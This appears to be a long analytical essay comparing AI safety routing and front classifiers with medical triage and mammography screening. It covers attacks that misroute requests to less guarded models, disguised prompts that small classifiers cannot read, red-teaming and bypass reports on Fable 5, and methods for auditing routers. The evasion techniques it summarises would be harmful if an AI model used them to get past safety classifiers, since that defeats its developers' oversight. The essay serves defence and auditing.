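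The method is also expensive, because a router that copied Hu's test would send half its traffic to the careful model. A narrower band costs less but can miss the worst errors. In the three-group example, a router that also escalated everything scoring between 0.8% and 1% would still miss the middle group, which looks clearly safe at 0.5%. Extending the band down to 0.25% would catch the group, but the developer would first have to know that the scores were four times too low.

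## How far the medical evidence applies to model routing

Hospitals have published far more about their sorting errors than AI companies have about theirs. Using the hospital figures to judge routers requires an argument by analogy:

1. Triage and routing both sort cases early, with partial information.
2. In both, a miss costs more than a false alarm.
3. In both, errors are most common in rare and atypical cases.
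4. A router's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its safety.

If 1 in 1,000 requests is risky, a classifier that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate but misses every risky request. This is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the medical studies. Those studies are evidence that this kind of failure occurs in practice, even among trained staff. The Californian nurses under-triaged few patients overall, but they under-triaged most of those who needed lifesaving treatment within the hour. Whether routers fail as often, or for the same reasons, depends on how closely routing resembles triage.

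### How similar the two tasks are

*Evaluation of Nurse‐Led Triage in the Emergency Department* (Selva‐Medrano, Laredo‐Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) found that nurses' recorded triage assessments at a hospital in Albacete, Spain, lasted an average of 16 to 39 seconds, depending on the urgency level. Later examinations and tests supply what the nurse didn't know.

A front classifier often reads the same text as the receiving model. It has no access to the user's identity, intentions or later messages. A doctor can order a blood test to fill gaps left at triage, but the receiving model has no such test, and a misuser can lie in response to its questions. Routing most resembles triage at the start of a long conversation or an agent's task, when most of the relevant material hasn't arrived yet.

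In medicine, underestimating urgency can do more harm than overestimating it. *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres* reports many stories from staff in South Africa's Western Cape about patients rated "green", or non-urgent, who died in the waiting area or after going home. *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services* reports that staff generally thought it better to overestimate urgency than to underestimate it. The same imbalance applies to escalation between models, and it may be stronger there because an unnecessary switch doesn't take a bed or staff time from anyone else.

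Misses and false alarms have different consequences in fallback than in medical triage. Many misses in fallback do no harm, because most people who ask about network scanning don't plan to attack anyone, but a serious miss may be impossible to undo. An under-triaged patient is often still in the building when someone notices the mistake, while Anthropic can't take back working attack code. An over-triaged patient gets more care than necessary, but a vaccine researcher whom the classifier flags gets less help than the work requires, which for the researcher is closer to under-triage. Trauma surgeons' acceptance of frequent over-triage therefore can't justify a wide safety margin in fallback.

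The evidence that errors are concentrated in rare cases is mixed. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT Health tended towards the middle of its four-level scale, perhaps because its training data contained few extreme cases. A classifier that only flags or doesn't flag has no middle level. In Hu's tests, one model tended towards misses and another towards false alarms.

The medical evidence applies better to atypical cases. The Polish safety classifier gave true self-harm cases much lower scores when the wording was unfamiliar. Similarly, nurses more often gave a middling priority to conditions whose patients tended not to report the expected symptom.

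### Where routing differs from triage

Patients seldom try to deceive a triage nurse, though some exaggerate to be seen sooner and some hide suicidal thoughts. A tumour's appearance doesn't depend on whether a radiologist missed the last one. A hospital's miss rate this year is therefore a reasonable forecast of next year's. In fallback, a misuser who finds wording that gets past the classifier can reuse and share it, so the miss rate can rise even if the classifier stays the same. This matters less in escalation, although users who dislike being switched may learn to avoid the words that trigger a switch.

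Triage staff can also correct an early mistake. According to *Implementation of the Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, a valid triage system requires staff to reassess every patient. But across 493,211 emergency visits, Selva‐Medrano and colleagues found that staff re-evaluated only 21.7% of patients at the most urgent level and 10.3% at level IV, the second least urgent. About two-thirds of all patients were at level IV, so by a rough calculation they made up more than half of those re-evaluated, even though nurses had given them a low priority. Re-evaluation didn't necessarily change a patient's rating, and patients who stayed longer had more time to be re-evaluated.

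A nurse can recheck a patient whose condition may have changed, but a router that picks a model once, before a task begins, does not recheck its choice. ChatGPT's distress routing and Fable 5's classifiers do keep checking as a conversation continues. However, the same classifier will normally give the same message the same score, so a recheck is useful when the conversation has added something new or when a different checker reads it. Rechecking also helps less in fallback, where the first answer may already have caused harm.

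Hospitals eventually learn the outcomes of many triage decisions. In the Brazilian study *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, physicians entered a second urgency score at the end of each visit, when they knew what care the patient had needed. By that standard, 16,426 of 96,071 initial ratings (17%) were wrong. Patients whose initial rating was too low were more likely to need admission or have a critical outcome, which suggests that the second score reflected real differences in urgency.

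A chatbot provider rarely learns whether a user attempted suicide or whether an answer contributed to an attack. It can ask experts to judge the conversation, but they judge the same text the classifier read. Outcomes are similarly hard to learn in medicine once patients go home, as Alamoudi and colleagues found for automated triage in primary care.

Risky requests can also be much rarer than emergencies. Patients who needed lifesaving care within an hour made up about 0.5% of the Californian visits, ten times the share of ChatGPT messages that showed signs of suicidal thinking. Requests from people trying to build a biological weapon are presumably far rarer. This rarity makes average accuracy an even worse guide to safety. It also makes medicine's remedies harder to copy, because false alarms far outnumber the truly risky requests among those flagged, and testers need to check far more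 requests to find the same number of misses.

The largest difference from medical triage is that fallback deliberately uses a less capable model. Hospitals don't respond to a patient who looks dangerous by assigning a less able doctor. A doctor may withhold strong painkillers from someone suspected of reselling them, but triage studies don't measure that decision, so they offer no direct evidence on whether giving a suspected misuser a weaker model prevents harm.

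Developers have one advantage over hospitals because they can log requests and replay them. They can rerun a month of requests at a new threshold, or have both models answer the same request and compare the likely harm. A hospital cannot send the same patient through triage again to see what another nurse would have done.

The closest medical equivalent to replaying old requests is rerunning stored images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one mammography program on past scans. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, so a hospital that sorted scans by score would need to recheck its threshold after the update. Replay is less reliable for long conversations, because the user might have replied differently to a different answer. Developers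 also can't replay requests they haven't kept.

### The MASAI trial

Breast cancer screening provides the best medical evidence that a classifier can safely decide how much scrutiny a case gets. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to reading supported by the AI program Transpara.

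In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a program that scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. A high score brought more scrutiny, as escalation does in model routing. For scans scoring 8 or higher, the program also marked suspicious areas on the image.

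The detection and workload figures below come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The last three rows come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening, either before the next screening or within two years.

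| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (women called back without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Some of the 76 extra cancers might never have caused harm, since 23 were still confined to where they began.

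The interval cancers matter most for safety, because they include the cancers that screening missed. The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. They estimated a 12% fall, with a confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial therefore met its goal but did not establish a reduction, although Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presents the 12% as an established reduction.

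MASAI also tested several changes at once. Radiologists had their workload sorted by risk, and they also saw the risk scores and the marks. The researchers hoped that knowing the score would make radiologists more alert on high-risk scans and less prone to false alarms on low-risk ones. The routing removed the second reader from about 92% of scans, which would not be expected to find more cancers, so the extra detection more likely came from the marks and the scores. An AI service could similarly tell the receiving model why the classifier flagged a request.

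Other evidence suggests that the reduction in workload wasn't due to chance. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière pooled studies of different ways to use AI and concluded that triage designs consistently halve radiologists' workload without reducing detection. Replacing the second radiologist with an algorithm was less promising, since it may only move the work to meetings that settle disagreements.

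### The conditions that made it safe

At least one radiologist read every scan, including those the program considered low risk. Lång and colleagues found that, among the first 80,033 women, 36 of the 244 cancers detected in the AI group (15%) were in scans that only one radiologist read. If no radiologist had read those scans, the group's detection rate would have been 5.2 per 1,000 women, barely above the control group's 5.1.

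These radiologists could also use information that wasn't in the image. About a quarter of the women they called back from the single-reading group had reported symptoms, such as a lump. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. They could also overrule the program. They were told to call back the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously false, and they called back only 38.9% of those women. When the software failed to analyse 342 scans, those scans got the usual double reading, so the failure led to more scrutiny.

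A later Spanish trial went further by leaving low-risk scans to the AI. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists did not need to read two-thirds of scans under this approach. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but the share of women called back also rose. The result suggests that a branch with no human reader can work. But radiologists also read every scan in the standard way, so no woman's care depended on the AI alone.

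The MASAI researchers also knew the base rate. The local programme normally found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, so they set a safety limit of 3 per 1,000, at which they could halt the trial. They monitored the call-back rate too, because a drop could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. Even so, the scores didn't fit the local population perfectly. The manufacturer had calibrated the program to give about 10% of scans a score of 10, but only 7.2% received one.

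Most developers don't know how many dangerous requests they receive, so when fewer requests are flagged, they can't easily tell whether there were fewer dangerous ones or the classifier is missing more of them. The rarity of dangerous requests would also make a similar trial much harder. In the MASAI trial, about 1 in 14 scans with a score of 10 contained a cancer. If only 1 in 10,000 women had a detectable cancer and the program's sensitivity and specificity were unchanged, that share would fall to about 1 in 790. The trial would have needed more than 6 million women to find as many cancers as it did.

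Finally, researchers followed the women whom radiologists had cleared. Without this step, the results can be misleading. In Norway, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* used a different program to score past scans. The 70% with the lowest scores contained only 1.8% of the cancers found at screening, but 34.5% of the interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings). Leaving those scans unread would seem to miss 107 of 5,977 cancers, but the count rises to 732 of 7,789, or 9.4%, when interval cancers are included. Radiologists had not caught the interval cancers either, and some may not have been visible on the scans.

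### What carries over to escalation and fallback

Escalation, in which an AI service sends a worrying conversation to a more careful model, has the closest medical parallels. The Swedish trial in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* used AI to score women whose mammograms radiologists had already cleared. It invited those with the top 6.9% of scores to take part, then randomly chose which of them would get a more sensitive MRI scan.

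MASAI supports this approach if the default model is good enough to handle many of the cases the classifier misses, as a single experienced radiologist was in the trial. A chatbot whose default model answers people in crisis badly doesn't meet that condition. Rechecking also applies well to chatbots, because a person in distress often stays in the conversation and reveals more.

Flagged cases must also be handled better than they would have been otherwise. In a trial at five British hospitals, AI moved suspicious chest X-rays up the queue. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust whose radiographer led the trial, reported no significant effect on the time to a lung cancer diagnosis, with medians of 44 and 46 days. Patients still had to wait for scans, clinic appointments and meetings between specialists. Similarly, flagging a suicidal message achieves little if the model that receives it replies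 no better than the original model would have, or if nobody reads the alert.

Medicine's methods apply to fallback better than its reassuring results do. Developers can count misses as a share of risky requests, test unusual cases, check thresholds on their own traffic and default to the more cautious option when software fails. But when the AI in the MASAI trial missed a cancer, a specialist still checked the scan for cancer. When a fallback classifier misses a risky request, the request goes to the model that can help a misuser most, and only that model's training and any later checks can stop it from helping.

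The medical error rates don't carry over to model routing. The 5% limit on under-triage in trauma care and the 15% of cancers in MASAI's single-reading group both depend on particular patients, staff and definitions of a miss. A router could do much better or much worse, and its developer can find out only by measuring the router's misses.

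## Deliberate evasion of the classifier

An attack on a router only has to change which model answers, whereas a jailbreak has to get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A router attack can therefore succeed even when the models are no easier to fool than before. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) defined this as a separate safety problem. They studied attacks aimed at cost and left open how far misrouting could help harmful requests get past safeguards.

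### What attackers want and what they know

Zhang and colleagues group attacks on routers by three aims, the first of which is to reach a more expensive model. Suppose an app charges 2 cents a question because it expects a cheap model to answer most of them, while buying the strong model directly costs 5 cents a question. A customer who gets every question sent to the strong model saves 3 cents each time, at the app owner's expense. Shafran and colleagues call this arbitrage. A saboteur could do the same just to run up the owner's bill.

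The second aim is to give someone else a worse answer. The attacker has to control something between that person and the router, such as a compromised app, and use it to alter the request. The third aim is to reach a less guarded model, and in this case the attacker is the user.

These categories describe routers that save money, where the less guarded model is usually the weaker one. When a classifier instead sends risky requests to a fallback model, someone attempting misuse wants to stay with the stronger model.

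Attackers also differ in what they know about the router. Some have its learned weights, and others can see only its scores. An attacker with no access to the router can develop attacks on a different one and hope they also work on the target. Ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude have almost as little access, although they can tell from each visible switch between models whether a request got through.

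Bhatti and Vaddina also consider attackers who know which model will answer. In one of their tests, tailoring hidden instructions to GPT-5.4 cut the rate at which the model visibly recognised the attack by 19.6 percentage points. The other models' rates were already too low to fall further. This is a small reason not to tell users which model they have been switched to, but users of most services pick their model by name anyway.

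### RerouteGuard

Several studies have shown that people can steer routers by altering the text of a request. Zhang and colleagues measured how serious the problem is and built a detector for it called RerouteGuard.

In the test, the four RouteLLM routers chose between GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one. The table shows how many of the 250 harmful prompts succeeded, first with normal routing and then with an attacker trying to steer the prompts to Mixtral.

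| Router | Normal routing | Attacker sees the router's scores | Attacker knows nothing about the router |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small text classifier | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Similarity to past questions | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 model | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

Sending every prompt to Mixtral would have given a success rate of 76%, so the best attack on the matrix factorisation router removed nearly all the protection that GPT-4o provided. The other routers were harder to manipulate. One attack on the Llama-based router backfired slightly, probably because the altered prompts looked more complex and so went to the stronger model.

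For the same reason, attackers found it easier to push questions up to the expensive model than down to the cheaper one. An attacker who could see the scores moved 86% to 99% of the easier mathematics questions up to GPT-4o, depending on the router. In the other direction, the range was 10% to 95%. Someone trying to misuse a fallback system also wants the stronger model, but the same alterations may not work on a fallback classifier, which is designed to detect danger rather than difficulty.

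RerouteGuard is a small text classifier that reads each request before the router does. To train it, the researchers made altered versions of 11,557 questions that all four routers rated as relatively easy. They then trained the classifier to tell pairs of the same kind (both normal or both altered) from mixed pairs. In about half of the mixed pairs, the two questions were identical apart from the alteration, so the classifier couldn't rely on the topic.

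When a new request arrives, RerouteGuard compares it with four normal questions from the training data and blocks it if at least three comparisons indicate a mixed pair. A version that learned from single questions, without comparisons, wrongly flagged more than 85% of normal multiple-choice and mathematics questions, probably because they looked unlike the open-ended questions it had trained on.

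In the tests, RerouteGuard caught almost every altered request and took 0.009 seconds to check each one. Existing defences did much worse. A filter for unnatural text missed every alteration written in ordinary language. Letting the four routers vote barely helped, because alterations that worked on one router tended to work on the others.

The paper gives RerouteGuard's average false-alarm rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. Its accuracy on 11,421 genuinely difficult questions was 96%, so it would have blocked about 4% of them. Half of the requests in the main tests were attacks, a far higher share than a real service would receive. If 1 request in 1,000 were an attack and RerouteGuard caught them all, about 1 flag in 26 would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, and about 1 in 41 at 4%.

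Blocking that many honest users may be unacceptable. The operator could send flagged requests to the more careful model instead, but if that model is also more expensive, an attacker can run up the operator's bill by getting requests flagged.

RerouteGuard's detection rate comes from tests on new examples produced by the same three attack methods as its training data, so it may not hold for other attacks. Attackers who knew the inner workings of both the router and the detector, and designed their alterations to beat both, succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. Those who could see only the scores failed every time. An operator who installs a published detector can therefore expect less protection than one who keeps the detector private.

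None of the detection tests used harmful requests, which is the larger gap for safety routing. The tests covered ordinary questions, four research routers and one pair of older models. RerouteGuard also looks for signs of tampering, and a dangerous request that a misuser has simply worded innocently contains few of them.

### Giving the user's text less control

Another defence is to limit how the text of a request can affect routing. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* recommends basing routing on information that the application controls, such as the type of task, the customer's account tier and a fixed list of safety rules. A router that reads untrusted text should not be able to relax those rules.

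*ROPE* (2026) tested a version of this idea in a system that protects AI agents from hidden instructions. Its router decides which sources an agent may use for each piece of information it needs, not which model to use, and it can tighten or loosen a default rule. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, 0.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.6% to 5.8% for three cheaper models. When the researchers allowed the router only to tighten the rule, the success rate fell to zero for all four models.

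A model router could likewise let a user's text move a request to the more careful branch but never out of it. The drawback is that honest explanations could not lift a flag either, so a penetration tester with an authorised job would need another way to clear it, such as an identity check.

Developers also have to protect the router's training data. If they retrain the router on its own past decisions, someone who submits enough requests and tracks which model receives each one may be able to bias later versions.

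### When the classifier understands less than the model

A front classifier must use little compute because it processes every request, so it is usually a small model. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5 guarded the much more capable Claude Opus 4. If a user can express a request in a form that the large model can interpret and the small one can't, the classifier has no basis for flagging it. Training the classifier better narrows this gap, but each more capable main model can widen it again.

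Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, there are harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, however much it is trained. They also describe a natural setting in which filtering the model's answers is computationally intractable. They conclude that filters outside the model cannot provide safety by themselves. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that attackers can easily use such prompts against Claude or ChatGPT.

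One practical response is to check the answer as well as the request, because the answer has to contain something the misuser can use, however well they disguise the question. The misuser can ask for a disguised answer too, but this makes the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on a hard science test on which Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other, compared with about 25% for guessing. Because the drop varied so much, the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

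Disguises are even harder to pull off when the classifier reads the answer together with the request. The older system judged the two separately, and attackers found four ways to make it answer all eight test questions in substantial detail, each taking an average of 27 hours to find. They found only one such way against the combined classifier, and it took 100 hours. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the combined classifier's lower overall rate of successful attacks.

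Checking answers works best when the developer knows exactly what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an output filter let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence tested eventually failed. The filter only had to search for a short list of known secrets, but nobody can list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon.

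The second response is to use a probe that reads the main model's internal signals. The probe can draw on information the model has extracted from the request, including things a small outside classifier would miss. This fits Ball and colleagues' conclusion that developers need access to the model's internals. A simple probe can still miss attacks, because it recognises only patterns like those in its training data. It also works only once the main model has started processing the request. It therefore suits a system like Fable 5's, which can stop the main model and switch to another, better than a router that must choose before any model has run.

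The third defense is to watch accounts over time. Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose requests reach the strong model unusually often. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Business customers can't opt out. Anthropic says it won't train new models on the data and that it logs every time a person looks at it.

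Monitoring becomes more effective the more attempts an attack needs. If a monitor detects only 5% of individual attempts, it has a 92% chance of detecting at least one in 50, assuming detections are independent. An attacker can lower that chance by using several accounts or by practising on another system first. Detection may also come after the harmful answer, so monitoring is better at limiting repeated successes than at preventing the first.

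### Testing Fable 5 before launch

Fable 5 combines all three responses. Before its release, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack its cybersecurity safeguards. The main worry was a universal jailbreak, which unlocks most or all harmful tasks in a field, whereas a task-specific jailbreak unlocks only one.

In a public bug bounty, people made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. They found two task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks, and no universal one. A private competition produced no jailbreaks in 2,000 attempts. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could back up and retry when blocked. The attacker completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

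The bounty was easier to withstand than a real attack would be. Participants couldn't automate their attempts or rewind a conversation after a block, and the public contest used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards instead of Fable 5. In Cunningham and colleagues' earlier work, no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for their first two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

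The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got further with Fable 5. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute called these results interim and was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

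Another tester, Trajectory Labs, needed five days to adapt an attack to the launch safeguards, then used it to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. These results roughly match Anthropic's expectation that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The company's stated goal was to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them on a large scale.

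Computer Weekly reports that the institute found a way past every system it tested, but that finding a universal jailbreak took its testers several hours on later generations of models, up from minutes on earlier ones. After the launch, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that both models resisted most automated attacks, and that most of the attacks that succeeded were ones that adapted over repeated tries.

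The safeguards can be slow to flag an attack even when nobody is trying to hide it. In a test of writing software exploits, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

Two days after the launch, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration. By 10 p.m. the next day, June 12, users had lost access to Fable 5.

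According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the bypass was minor because it had only entered the safety margin.

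If the comparison is right, the misrouting did no extra harm in these cases, because a correctly flagged request would have gone to Opus 4.8, which could have given the same help. But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. It doesn't show what the same technique would have produced on code with flaws that only Fable 5 could find, and the safeguards were supposed to withhold help with finding those flaws.

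Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it.

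Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. An administration official partly answered this by telling Axios that other models were not as dangerous as Mythos. On that view, a bypass that would be tolerable in a weaker model might not be tolerable in this one.

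The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may reveal something, but without enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks new ones. Anthropic did not publish how many extra false alarms the new classifier caused in routine coding.

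The company had therefore tightened its safeguards to stop something it considered low-risk. It later partly reversed the change. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 says the newer version lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, while its safeguards are still meant to block the same potentially dangerous exchanges as before.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) described the events very differently from the company, stating that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Anthropic disputed a separate public claim of a jailbreak. According to Kovacs, the company found that some of the published outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

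Such disagreements are hard to settle because no independent arbiter applied a shared standard. Anthropic judged the seriousness of a flaw in its own product. Moussouris had no role in the dispute, but she received the report from Anthropic. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the center found both extraordinarily strong. That finding does not explain why the government thought the old safeguards were too weak to leave in place.

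### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to rate jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has been drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
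|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools do as well | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
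| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can't lower it, but they can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

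The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before any other tool could would have received a high rating. The same discovery would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Under this rule, the Amazon jailbreak would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is accepted, and the other three axes wouldn't matter. The dispute would then be about how to test capability gain. Testing the technique only on the flaws in Amazon's report might give a different result from testing it on much harder ones. With a shared scale, the two sides could at least see where they disagree.

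Comparing the help a jailbreak gives with what other tools offer makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since blocking help that is freely available elsewhere protects nobody. The comparison is less suitable for judging how dangerous AI has become overall, because the same jailbreak ranks lower as rival models improve, even though an attacker can do just as much damage with it.

The draft covers only cybersecurity, and it names no independent body to do the scoring. Anthropic has invited researchers to report possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, and has promised the US government early access to test new models and their safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the institute's testers had made the most progress against Fable 5's safeguards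 before that model's launch.

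## How to audit a routed system

An auditor who checks only the requests that a front classifier flagged will find false alarms but no misses, because every miss is among the requests the classifier let through. Sensitivity will look perfect. Medical researchers call this verification bias, and avoiding it is probably the most laborious part of an audit. A workable order for the whole job is:

1. Record the versions of the classifier and both models, and the threshold, and keep them fixed during the audit.
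2. Have experts label random samples of flagged and unflagged requests.
3. Send the same requests to both models and compare the harm.
4. Test pairs of requests that differ in one detail, and compare results by language and user group.
5. Replay whole conversations.
6. Let skilled testers attack the system and adapt to its responses.
7. Repeat all of this after any change.

### Correcting for requests nobody checked

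*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of 500 people who have a cancer scan. The scan looks abnormal for 100 people, of whom 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of these have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of these have cancer. Among the people who have biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

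A correction devised by Begg and Greenes assumes that the people checked in each group resemble the rest of that group. Two-thirds of the biopsies after abnormal scans found cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among the 100. One in eight biopsies after normal scans did, which suggests 50 among the 400. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%. In general,

sensitivity = n₁r₁ / (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂),

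where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the checked cases in each group that prove risky. For a cascade, the auditor can do the same sum for each combination of results, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for three screening tests.

Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

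The correction becomes unreliable when checkers find very few misses. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%, and with none it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after finding no misses. One miss would have cut that to 70%. The estimate from a study of heart scans was much more stable because the study had found 32 misses. Its sensitivity was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40.

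The correction also requires the auditor to choose unflagged requests at random. Requests that users complained about, or that came from accounts the provider later banned, are riskier than the rest. Adding them to the sample would make r₂ too high and the classifier look worse than it is. They are still worth reading, but the auditor should count them separately.

### The Cribari matrix

Trauma centres can check more of their decisions, because staff eventually examine the patients who come in. Staff rate each patient's injuries with the Injury Severity Score and usually call anything above 15 severe. The Cribari matrix compares severity with whether the hospital called its full trauma team. Its under-triage rate is the share of patients treated without the full team who were severely injured.

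That denominator includes everyone with minor injuries, so the rate can look good at a hospital that misses most of its severe cases. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team* (Linder, Holmberg and colleagues, 2019) studied five Swedish hospitals before and after the rules for calling the trauma team changed. *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* (Dunham, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied both denominators at one centre in Ohio, and *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury* applied them to another group of Swedish patients.

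| Patients | Severely injured without the full team | Share of all patients without the full team (Cribari) | Share of all severely injured patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five Swedish hospitals, old rules | 50 | 4.8% | 53.8% |
| Five Swedish hospitals, new rules | 39 | 7.1% | 49.4% |
| Ohio centre | 363 | 21.7% | 64.2% |
| Other Swedish patients | 47 | 11.2% | 28.8% |

Under the old rules, the Swedish hospitals kept their Cribari rate within the 5% limit while failing to call the full team for more than half of their severely injured patients. Under the new rules, staff no longer called a smaller team for many people with trivial injuries. This removed those people from the rate's denominator, and the rate rose above the limit even though the hospitals missed a slightly smaller share of severe injuries. Neither change was statistically significant.

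A router makes the flaw worse because risky requests are rare. In the earlier example of a million requests, the classifier missed 50 risky requests among 989,060 unflagged ones, a Cribari rate of 0.005%. With no classifier, the rate would still be only 0.1%. An auditor should therefore divide misses by all risky requests.

The injury score is also an imperfect standard. In the other Swedish study, 21% of patients classified as over-triaged by the matrix needed an emergency intervention, compared with 10.6% of those classified as under-triaged. Labeling requests "risky" by topic alone could be just as misleading about which misses matter.

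The matrix is more useful for choosing which records to read. The Washington State Department of Health tells trauma centres to treat the matrix's results as potential errors. The department also describes a manual count of patients who met a centre's own criteria but didn't get a trauma team. The equivalent count for a router would reveal software faults, such as requests that stayed with the default model despite scoring above the threshold, but it couldn't show whether the threshold is right.

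### Finding 50 misses among 989,060 requests

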